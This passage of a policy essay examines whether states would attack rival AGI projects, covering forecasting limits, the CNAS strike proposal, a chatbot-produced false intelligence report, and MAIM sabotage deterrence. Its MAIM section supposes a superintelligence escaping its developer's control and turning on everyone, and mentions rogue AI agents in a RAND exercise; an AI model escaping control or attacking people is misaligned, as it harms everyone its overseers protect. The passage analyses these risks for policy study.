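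A state with AGI could escape this situation only by destroying almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or by stopping almost all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon thinks neither is likely. A disarming attack involves thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could test it beforehand under real conditions. Its planners could not reliably estimate their chance of success, however good their computers were. The rival could also respond with more decoys, better-protected communications and other ways of delivering its weapons. Fearon admits he would have no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he doubts nuclear weapons would be among the five most important problems in such a world.

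He also objects to assuming that AGI could do anything the laws of physics permit. If leaders assumed this, the only rational policy would be to destroy AGI research everywhere at once, by force if necessary. Racing to get AGI first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with godlike powers. Few people who warn of a decisive lead recommend destroying the research, which suggests they have some limits on AGI's power in mind. A forecast would be more useful to leaders if it stated those limits.

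Fearon also argues that a state would need time to turn AGI into military power. AGI might quickly design a brilliant drone swarm, but the state would still have to build factories, organise production and teach its forces to use the drones. Each step requires large numbers of people and organisations to change what they do, and many of them will disagree. Mueller likewise expects AGI to take more than a few years after it arrives to spread widely through major economies and armed forces. A rival would have some of that time to copy the technology or find a way to counter it.

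These delays can weaken the motive to attack. As Powell's argument implies, a gradual shift in power leaves more room for a bargain. A government that expects years between a rival's AGI and its military use can also wait for better evidence, but only if it will still be able to stop the project later. If it expects the rival to become harder to attack each year, it might still prefer to act early.

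Cyberattack could be the exception, because it needs no new factories. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that better cyberattacks would still leave an enemy far from defenceless. Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber capabilities against Ukraine, but it has not disabled Ukrainian society. The essay also argues that an AGI would have no reliable way into critical systems that are not connected to outside networks.

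The record so far may be a poor guide to what AI agents will do. Sulmeyer (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations, to work within complicated secrecy rules and to assemble enough experts for sophisticated, large-scale attacks. AI agents could directly relieve the shortage of experts. They might do less to help a government predict the effects of attacking a rival's power grid, which it would want to know before relying on such an attack.

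Fearon still allows for smaller gains. A state that was first to use AGI in battle might seize territory that its nuclear-armed rival did not consider vital, or defeat a country without nuclear weapons. He also accepts that a state's conventional operations could benefit greatly, at least for a while, if it alone could find the weaknesses in its own networks and disable its enemy's, though he doesn't know whether this is realistic.

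Fearon's argument that an AI lead would not be decisive is most convincing about national survival, because a country can hide its submarines without matching the enemy's AI. But states have gone to war over less than survival. A Chinese government might accept that American AGI could never disarm it and still fear losing any chance of taking Taiwan. His argument also depends on nuclear powers strengthening their forces in time, and he warns that the resulting arms race could itself be dangerous. He thinks a leader who believed a disarming attack had become easier would probably still not plan one. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

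Accurate forecasts could therefore reduce the temptation to attack if they covered both when AGI would arrive and what it would do. Robert Johnson's study did this for China's nuclear bomb.

### Sabotage may tempt sceptics too

Fearon's argument mostly concerns war and invasion, and gives much less reason to rule out sabotage. Mueller expects a major war to remain the easiest kind of attack to deter, because the losses it would bring are obvious. More limited attacks may look safer, less expensive or easier to conceal. He adds that if a government would lose little by attacking, it has little reason not to try, even with a very small chance of success. A state that is losing the race might also accept retaliation against its own AI sector if it expected the rival to lose more.

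In the earlier illustration, the sceptic expected to lose 12 from the rival's AGI and would not accept a loss of 40 to prevent it. Suppose sabotage has just a 10% chance of stopping the project, but the attacker loses only 1 by trying it. Sabotage then prevents an average loss of 1.2, so even the sceptic finds it worthwhile. If it also brings a 1% chance of a war in which the attacker loses 100, the expected loss from sabotage rises to 2 and the sceptic holds back. The believer would still go ahead unless the chance of war exceeded about 5.5%. A leader who underestimates the risk of escalation even slightly could therefore make the wrong decision.

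A government could reduce a rival's temptation to attack, without changing anyone's beliefs about AGI, by making its AI projects harder to stop. Burdette and Demelash suggest spreading AI development over several well-protected data centres, so that an attacker cannot halt it by destroying one or two. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

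Mueller notes that the American AI industry is already difficult to attack effectively because it is large and diverse. Further protection could be expensive and might slow research, and private companies may resist paying for it unless they are convinced of the danger. Dispersing AI projects to protect them could also make a rival's intelligence about their progress less accurate, because a foreign government can follow one enormous data centre more easily than twenty scattered ones. In the bomb builder's game, less accurate intelligence could bring back mistaken attacks. Protection would still help if it made attacks so unlikely to succeed that even a badly informed government saw no point in them.

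### What people advised in RAND's exercises

Nobody has yet had to decide whether to attack an AGI project, but some people have rehearsed a related decision in an exercise called "Two Moonshots". *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the exercise. In each run, participants met under a simulated national security adviser to recommend a course of action to the president. They first received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company had passed a performance threshold that it described as AGI, and wanted direct government support.

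The participants had to decide whether to believe both technical claims before deciding how to respond. The intelligence described a Chinese plan to finish in 12 months, which is weaker evidence than a forecast that the work will be finished by then. The company had an obvious interest in describing its product as AGI. Participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage and what the longer-term benefits might be.

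Participants' advice depended heavily on whether they thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage. Those who did wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants' views on this also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable. They also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently.

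Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity from AI tended to recommend countering China's progress or speeding up America's, while those who stressed safety were more willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Better evidence that AGI is dangerous to everyone might therefore lead some officials to seek an agreement, even if its arrival date stayed the same. Many participants also favoured less confrontational ways to help American companies, such as more investment, looser energy regulation and access to government data, some of it classified.

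These results support the view that beliefs about the consequences of AGI affect how people respond to a forecast, but they don't establish how much. The participants who believed in a first-mover advantage may already have been more hawkish, and that outlook could explain both their belief and their advice. Six runs are also too few to estimate how often a real government would choose a given response.

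A role-play can reveal which questions people ask, where they disagree and what information they lack, but it cannot reproduce the fear of starting a real war, the influence of a president's political interests or months of argument between departments. The designers also choose what the players know. If a scenario opens with a rival's 12-month plan, the players may spend most of their time on the deadline, even though a real intelligence service would probably give them dates with caveats. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report covers another exercise in the series, in which rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack. It offers only an "initial view" of what policymakers might face, which seems the right level of confidence.

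A more direct test would give similar groups the same scenario but different forecasts. Some groups might learn that China would probably reach AGI in 12 months, and others that it might take anywhere from one to ten years. If the organisers assigned the forecasts at random, they could separate the effect of the sharper forecast on the groups' advice from the opinions the players brought with them, though the players would still know that nobody would die.

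### A proposal to prepare for strikes on China

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* drew wide attention in September 2026 because it discussed military strikes on Chinese data centres. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. The executive summary does not mention strikes. Besides the exercise on intervening against China, it calls for a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the main performance thresholds of frontier models, and for preparations to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

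According to *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), Stokes writes in the report's main text that the state that is behind could try to sabotage the leader's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack. He thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Wilkins also quotes the remark that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". But the French-language article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* reports that Stokes describes strikes as the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

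Some coverage made the CNAS report sound more certain than it is. Wilkins, who summed up the proposal as "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens", wrote that the report assumes AGI is inevitable. But CNAS makes no judgement about whether AGI will arrive. It supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists in order to examine the consequences. The report plans for a Chinese lead rather than forecasting one, though planning for an unlikely event can also make it seem more probable than it is.

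At an online event on September 3, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. A demanding standard set in advance might restrain a future president, much as President Bush's insistence on evidence of a weapons programme kept him from bombing Syria's reactor. But the same work could also give that president a list of targets and a prepared argument for attacking them. Which effect was stronger would depend partly on whether the agencies asked what China could do with AGI, as well as how close China was to building it. That question is essential if, as Stokes argues, AGI would not automatically bring dominance. Tracking inputs and thresholds would then be less useful on its own, because it would not show whether China could turn AGI into power.

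William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight in Washington, objected that any strike on Chinese data centres would risk war between two nuclear powers. He thought it extremely reckless to attack them because of how China might or might not use them in future, according to *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article on 华侨网, a Chinese-language site in Canada. His objection applies to any preventive attack, but it is stronger when the data centres may also serve hospitals and shops.

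Chinese commentators made a similar point more angrily. The news site Guancha (观察者网), in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), complained that the report used a hypothetical technology to justify attacking civilian infrastructure, and so pushed technological competition towards open war. The Canadian site's article argued that competition over technology does not justify war. It acknowledged that a think tank's report is not American policy, but said that openly discussing such strikes still poisons the atmosphere. The Shanghai outlet Kankan News (看看新闻全球眼), in *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), consulted Peng Jiahao, a researcher at a Shanghai AI institute, and its headline attributed the talk of attacks to American desperation.

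These articles show how easily a Chinese reader could take a proposal to plan for a remote possibility as a sign of hostile intent, though they don't show what China's leaders privately concluded. In Burdette and Demelash's framework, a government that comes to see conflict as inevitable has a stronger motive to take preventive action. American discussion of strikes could therefore increase the danger to American data centres, even if nobody in Washington intended to carry them out.

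The proposal could also make it harder to follow CNAS's recommendation to talk to China about AGI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. American negotiators might one day use it to ask how many chips a Chinese project has, or what its latest model can do. Chinese officials would be less likely to answer if they thought the Pentagon wanted the answers to choose its targets.

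## How well can anyone forecast a rival's AI lead?

If Chinese officials will not say how many chips a project has or what its latest model can do, American analysts have to estimate this from outside, as Chinese analysts do for American laboratories. In some ways both groups are better placed than the CIA was in 1961, when it knew little about China's bomb programme except that it existed. AI companies publish test scores when they release their models, and anyone can download and test several of the best Chinese models.

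AI advances still surprise governments. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that American defence and intelligence agencies had spent billions on AI but had mostly failed to anticipate the power of Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking skills, or the possibility that China was months from cheaper versions of its own. A laboratory in Beijing that was trying to hide its work should be much harder to forecast than Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco.

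### Chips, electricity and buildings

Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which need power, cooling and a building to house them. Satellite photographs can show a large data centre being built long before it opens. Analysts can use the site's substations and cooling equipment to estimate how much electricity it could use, and therefore how many chips it could run. Chipmakers' sales figures and customs records offer a partial check, though smuggling and the renting of computers abroad make them less reliable.

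Suppose analysts correctly estimate a site's power at 100 megawatts, and each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. The site then runs about 67,000 chips, but the photographs don't show what the chips are doing. If the owner uses between 20% and 80% of them to train new models and the rest to serve customers, between 13,000 and 53,000 are training. The analysts also don't know how efficient the owner's methods are. If its researchers have found a way to train a model with a third of the usual computing, 53,000 chips can do the work of 160,000. So even with a correct power estimate, the site's training capacity could be equivalent to anywhere from 13,000 to 160,000 chips using the usual methods, a twelvefold range.

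Better algorithms are especially hard to detect, because a new method may exist only in some code and the heads of a few researchers. American analysts had a similar difficulty with China's nuclear plants, which they found but misjudged.

Physical evidence is more useful for ruling things out. A country with few advanced chips, no large data centres and no access to anyone else's is unlikely to be about to take the lead. A training run that needs a particular site also can't start before the site has electricity, which sets the earliest date it could begin. For forecasts a year or two ahead, this may be the best evidence about timing that a government can get without spies.

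### Papers, purchase notices and spies

Published research reveals which problems a laboratory is working on and how good its people are, and it can also reveal methods. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, has credited Kimi K3's performance to its own innovations in architecture, and the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) names several of them in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. Foreign researchers can test whether such methods work. But companies have good commercial reasons to keep their most valuable ideas secret, and a military project has even stronger reasons for secrecy.

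Armed forces also publish more than one might expect. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army issued in 2023 and 2024 for command, communications, surveillance and targeting technology. The requests are good evidence of the army's priorities and ambitions, but they are weak evidence of its capabilities because an army usually asks for what it does not yet have. AI also changes quickly, and the analysis came out more than a year after the last request it covers.

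Espionage could fill the largest gaps. A source inside a laboratory might know things that satellite photographs can't show, such as how an unreleased model performs or whether AI systems have begun to do most of the research. But a source may misunderstand the work or exaggerate it, and a rival that knows about the source can feed it false information. Officials may also give an accurate source too little weight, as they did in 1964 with agents who correctly predicted China's nuclear test. Even an honest and well-placed source can pass on only what the laboratory's researchers know, and they often can't tell what their next model will be able to do until they have trained it.

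### How far behind are the followers?

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for testing AI models, give the most direct public evidence of who is ahead. Most comparisons are between open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed models, which people can use only through the developer. The leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed models are American, so the gap between open-weight and closed models is a rough substitute for the gap between the two countries. It is only rough because a Chinese company may keep its best model closed or not release it at all.

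Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on a common index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first done as well. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

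A lag of this kind depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. Twenty-nine days later the lag was 93 days, an increase that could occur without a change in either side's best score. New releases shorten the lag more suddenly. According to 佘, many people thought the gap was widening again in the two months before Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, because there had been no impressive Chinese model. The new model was then set to cut the open-weight models' deficit on another index from 12 points to 3. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives the scores as 55 for Kimi and 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. A government could therefore have received very different estimates in September and November.

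The estimated lag also depends on the test. The research group Epoch AI has a separate measure of skill at cyberattack and cyberdefence, and its *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight model on that measure, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind in October 2026. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index between January and May. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older Chinese models on cyber tasks, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

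*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag much further behind on private tests than on public ones. A likely reason is that developers can train on published questions, by accident or on purpose, which raises a model's score without making it more capable. If so, a government that relied on public tests would think its rival was closer than it was.

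| Source | What was measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, December 2026 | 3 months (best Chinese model), 6 months (best American) |
| Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
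| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Observers disagree even about the size of past leads. 佘 credits Kimi K3 with cutting the lag from more than a year to about four months, but Epoch AI had already put it at around three months in October 2025. Comparisons over several years are harder still, because models eventually score too well on old tests for the results to distinguish them. SemiAnalysis deals with this by setting the best score in each period to 100. It finds that open models did not catch up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo until Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, more than a year after GPT-3.5 Turbo came out. Raschka puts the same Llama model only 71 days behind the closed models of its day. Both figures can be right, because Llama 3.1 405B was already far better than GPT-3.5 Turbo when it was released. But an official who saw only one of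 them could badly misjudge how fast followers catch up.

### Why the gap is not a forecast of a decisive lead

All of these figures compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real gap could be very different. Suppose an American company's public models are three months ahead of its Chinese competitor's. If the American company keeps each new model private for six months and the Chinese company releases everything immediately, the real gap is nine months. If the Chinese company waits six months and the American company releases immediately, the Chinese company is three months ahead. A secret state project might release nothing, and no benchmark would show that it existed.

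A gap in months is also a poor guide to the future if AI begins to speed up AI research. Suppose two laboratories progress at the same speed, with one three months ahead, and the leader's newest model then doubles the speed of its research. The other laboratory builds an equally good model three months later and doubles its own speed. After a year the leader is still three months ahead by the calendar, but those three months now represent six months of work at the old speed. If the follower never manages to automate its research, the gap after a year is 15 months of work. Both cases start with the same public gap. To tell them apart, a forecaster would need to know how much the leader's AI helps its researchers and whether the follower can do the same, and most of the evidence on that is inside the laboratories.

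How long a lead lasts depends partly on how followers catch up. American companies and agencies accuse Chinese developers of relying on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If they do rely on it, a leader could lengthen its lead by restricting access to its models, because a follower would struggle to match a model it couldn't query. 佘 argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro refutes the accusation, since it improved after American companies had tightened their defences. But one release doesn't settle the matter, because Moonshot, Kimi's developer, could have collected useful outputs before the defences improved, and it has an interest in describing its progress as original.

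How long an AI lead lasts may depend more on money than on either side's research methods. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies one area in which closed laboratories could pull clearly ahead, partly because they might train directly on user feedback. But it treats the long-term race between open and closed models as more about economics than ability. On that view, someone forecasting how long an American lead will last should study revenue and investment as closely as test scores.

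Points on an index also don't measure military power. Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and it is hard to say what that would be worth in a war. A model that is well behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox, which Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. A country that is six or seven months behind in cyber capability may still be able to do a lot of damage.

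### How far experts disagree about the date

Estimates of when anyone will build AGI vary much more than estimates of the gap between countries. The forecasts in the volume by Kreps and colleagues range from 2027 to 2040 or later, partly because the contributors define AGI differently.

Even a single expert's forecast can support opposite conclusions. Suppose an expert gives a median date of 2045 for AGI, meaning it is as likely to come after 2045 as before, but also sees a 15% chance of it before 2030. An official could accurately quote the 15% to alarm a president or the 2045 date to calm one.

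Experts may also change their minds. Suppose the same expert sees an unexpected breakthrough and brings the median date ten years closer. The new evidence might well justify the change, but the old estimate would have been a weak basis for an irreversible decision, and next year's evidence could move the new estimate just as far.

A government that expected AGI by 2030 might think it had only two or three years to attack, while one that expected it in 2040 could wait. But a forecast of when AGI will arrive doesn't predict which country will build it first.

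### Could AI make better forecasts?

Governments might hope that AI can predict more accurately when a rival will take the lead. The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments that compare AI bots with professional forecasters on ordinary questions about the near future. The professionals were clearly ahead in the early tournaments, but the bots could catch up.

A tie would show that the bots were about as good as the professionals on this kind of question, but not that either group could predict when China will build AGI. Forecasters learn on Metaculus because many questions are resolved soon. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 unrelated events an 80% chance, the chance that fewer than 70 happen is below 1%. If only 60 happen, the forecaster and everyone relying on the forecasts have good evidence that the estimates were too high.

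One outcome is weak evidence of which forecaster has the better method. A president might consider two advisers equally reliable, though one gives a 90% chance that a rival will have AGI by 2030 and the other gives 50%. If the rival succeeds, the president should raise the probability that the more confident adviser had the better method from 50% to only 64%. By then it would also be too late to use that information.

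Forecasters of ordinary questions can also usually draw on past cases. Someone forecasting whether the price of oil will pass a certain level by August can look at how often it has moved that far in four months. There is no such record for decisive leads in AI. The closest precedent may be the American nuclear monopoly, which is a single case and concerned a very different technology. Forecasters would have to agree in advance on what counted as a decisive lead, whereas a Metaculus question must have terms clear enough for somebody to settle it. A rival government might also try to mislead forecasters.

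A government could still use this skill by asking narrower questions, such as whether a Chinese model will match today's best American score on a private benchmark by March, or whether a particular data centre will be drawing 500 megawatts by June. Bots and people could answer hundreds of these questions, and officials could find out within months whose answers to trust. That would improve forecasts of whether a rival was keeping up and how fast. It would help much less with forecasting how large an advantage AGI would bring, because no such question about current models comes close to settling that.

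### The false report about a Chinese ship

Intelligence analysts already use AI to interpret evidence, and in the spring of 2026 this nearly caused a confrontation between the United States and China. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme circulated through the US military. CNN revealed the episode on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relied on four people familiar with it.

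An analyst at Special Operations Command questioned an AI chatbot about a Chinese ship, using intelligence related to its cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion about what was on board. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up this mistaken conclusion in the format that intelligence reports normally have. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like any other intelligence product.

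The military planned to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air, according to CNN passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had used AI to help produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called the operation off. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

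One anonymous source said the report was "entirely false" and, in that person's judgement, had "almost started a war". CNN wrote more cautiously that an American operation against a Chinese ship could have risked escalating into armed conflict. The government has not given its own version. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, did not immediately answer the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

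The report was persuasive but wrong, and its error concerned the present, not future AI progress. A forecast of a rival's AI lead would nevertheless pass through the same kind of organisation. The mistaken American estimate on Iraq in 2002 at least recorded some agencies' dissent, whereas a chatbot's conclusion in an official format includes none because nobody else has yet considered the evidence. CNN found that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for checking the systems' output.

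People may also check an AI's work less carefully than a colleague's. Defense One (2026) described research at the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time examining the results. They sometimes relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Nobody has shown that this happened to the analyst or the officers who read the report, but it would explain how the claim got so far.

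AI could also make separate reports less independent than they look. Suppose three agencies each have a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a rival's AI project. If their errors are unrelated, all three will raise a false alarm together in one case in 1,000. If all three put the same intercepts into the same chatbot and accept its answer, that rises to one case in ten. A president who heard three agencies agree would naturally assume they had reached their conclusions independently.

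The officials who stopped the boarding could recheck the evidence about the cargo, and as a last resort someone could have looked inside the ship. Someone checking a forecast that China will gain a decisive lead in 18 months can recheck the chip counts and test scores behind it, but can't inspect the lead itself because it doesn't exist yet.

### What can be known best

Of the four things a forecast can be about, a government can learn most about whether its rival is able to compete. Chips, power and large data centres are hard to hide entirely, and public models show the minimum that a country's laboratories can do. This evidence is most useful for identifying false alarms, since a country without the means is unlikely to succeed. It is less useful for judging whether a capable rival is trying to build AGI, and it can't establish whether anyone's current methods will produce it.

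The date is harder to forecast. Forecasters can say with some confidence how long a follower will take to match what the leader has already released, and most recent measurements fall between two and ten months. They cannot say with much confidence when anyone will reach AGI, since well-informed people differ by a decade or more. The forecast that might start a war, "China will have AGI in 2028", is therefore far less reliable than "China will have the equivalent of today's best American model within a year".

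Forecasters have at least a short record to use in predicting how long a lead will last. Since 2024, followers have repeatedly caught up with the models that leaders released, which is a reason to doubt that any lead would be permanent. That record could become unreliable if leaders kept their best models secret, or if AI took over the research and progress became much faster, and a decisive lead is most plausible under those same conditions.

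How large an advantage AGI would bring is the hardest thing to forecast. No country has had AGI, no benchmark measures its effect on the balance of power, and more accurate chip counts would not help much. In the earlier illustration, certainty that the rival would build AGI would hardly change the 12% chance of a decisive lead, while certainty that AGI would bring a very large advantage would raise it to 40%. The intelligence that governments can collect most easily therefore mostly concerns the questions that should affect their decision least.

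## What does Mutual Assured AI Malfunction propose, and would its threat hold?

A government might threaten a rival's AGI project even though nobody can forecast with much confidence how large an advantage AGI would give the rival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a system of deterrence based on such threats, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They argue that if every government expects this, none will make the bid. The threat of preventive attack, otherwise a danger, would then help keep the peace, provided that rivals seldom had to carry it out.

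The proposal drew many objections. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) responded to the main ones in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks founded and directs. The argument applies to any pair of rivals, but most critics assume that the United States is ahead and China is threatening to sabotage it.

### The argument, premise by premise

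A rival's superintelligence would threaten other states whether or not the rival could control it. If the rival kept control, it could use the system to design weapons nobody else could match, and perhaps to overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents. If it lost control, the system might turn on everyone. A threatened government would therefore have reason to stop the project even without knowing whether its rival could keep control. Hendrycks and Khoja think the danger of losing control would gravely worry even the rival's allies.

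The rival could not calm these fears by promising to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, such a promise by the United States would not reassure Russia. This is an extreme form of the commitment problem, because nobody could make a state with a decisive lead keep its promise.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that even a lead of a few months, which would normally cause less alarm, could become decisive if AI systems took over all AI research from humans and set off an intelligence explosion. They call this stage an "intelligence recursion". Most of the leading AI companies are planning for it, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments cannot base their national security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

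Another premise is that AI projects are easy to disrupt. A leading model needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Most laboratories have weak security against a determined state, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Better protection would take time and money that developers would rather put into their models.

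Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states able to stop a threatening AI project will sabotage it, and that a government which foresees the sabotage will hold back. Only the second conclusion makes MAIM a form of deterrence, since states might sabotage each other's projects even if the prospect deterred nobody.

Hendrycks and Khoja call the sabotage preemption, although the rival would not be about to attack. They reason that a powerful state would see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to its existence, and that pursuing such dominance could itself count as an act of war.

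### A ladder of sabotage

The threatened state would start with espionage, to learn how far the rival had got. If the project looked dangerous, the state could turn to covert sabotage, such as degrading a model's training, and then to open cyberattacks. Physical attacks on data centres would come later. The last step would be wider hostilities, in which the state attacked or threatened targets unrelated to AI.

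One reason for a state to start with mild measures is that they give its rival a chance to back down. David Abecassis suggests a less reassuring reason in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence. The attacker may not know which measures would work, so it may have to try mild ones before it can tell whether it needs severe ones.

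Hendrycks and Khoja also see early, limited attacks as a way to warn a rival that it has crossed a line when talks have failed. But covert sabotage is poorly suited to this. A company whose training run fails may blame its own engineers, and a government can't respond to a warning it hasn't noticed. If the attacker makes sure the victim knows who did it and why, it loses much of the safety that made covert action attractive.

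### A prediction and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will behave this way, and they recommend that governments make the resulting stand-off more stable. These two claims need different evidence. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, separates them in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* because he thinks that responses to the proposal have confused them. Someone answering for Hendrycks and colleagues' paper, in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, conceded that the distinction "could have been clearer".

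The timing of the prediction also varies. Delaney reads the original paper as saying that MAIM already exists. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short restatement in TIME, Hendrycks and his co-authors put it in the future, writing that "we expect it will become the default regime". The claim about the future is easier to defend. Abecassis asks why states have not already begun to threaten or sabotage each other's AI projects, beyond restricting exports. Perhaps nobody has yet made a bid for AI dominance that would provoke rival states. Or perhaps governments don't see a rival's AI lead as a reason for sabotage, in which case the prediction is wrong, at least for now.

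Hendrycks and Khoja recommend making sabotage more predictable. They want governments to explain which steps they would take and in what order, connect those steps to specific national interests, and discuss with rivals what each side would find unacceptable. They also want governments to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. The simplest version of MAIM needs no treaty. In more stable versions, states would let each other check where chips are and what data centres are doing, and would eventually rely on these checks more than on spies and saboteurs. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM can hold for some years, until states can build such a system of checks.

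Someone could accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation. Delaney compares three outcomes: sabotage leads to a nuclear war, sabotage or the threat of it leads to a negotiated slowdown, or China doesn't intervene and the United States races ahead alone. Which of these risks to run depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to learn to control superintelligence with and without extra time, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one dominated by the United States.

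### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, but the two threats work differently.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat is meant to prevent | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through AI |
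| When a state carries out the threat | After its rival attacks | Before its rival succeeds |
| Intended effect | Devastation of the attacker's country | Delay or failure of the AI project |
| What has to remain possible | Retaliation after a first strike | Successful sabotage of the rival's project |

Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts" the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first. Both superpowers looked for ways around this, but their leaders recognised that a large nuclear strike would be futile. Under MAIM, peace depends on each side believing that the other can strike first and succeed.

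Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and find most of them missing or doubtful for AI. A government would know that a nuclear attack was coming, who had launched it, and that it could retaliate with devastating force. It would be much less sure what a rival's AI project would do, or whether sabotage would stop it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that several of these objections judge MAIM by the wrong standard. They argue that a saboteur acts because a project looks dangerous, not to retaliate for an attack, so it doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. The victim doesn't need to know who sabotaged it either, because fear of sabotage can still discourage a project. This answers the objections about retaliation and identification well, but it doesn't resolve the doubt about whether sabotage would work. An unknown saboteur also can't easily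 negotiate, because a government that demands inspections in return for restraint has to identify itself.

Hendrycks and Khoja make a closer comparison, to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The comparison has become less encouraging since they made it in September 2025, because the attacks led to a long war without removing Iran's enriched uranium. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, unlike the United States and China.

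### Would sabotage delay a project for long enough?

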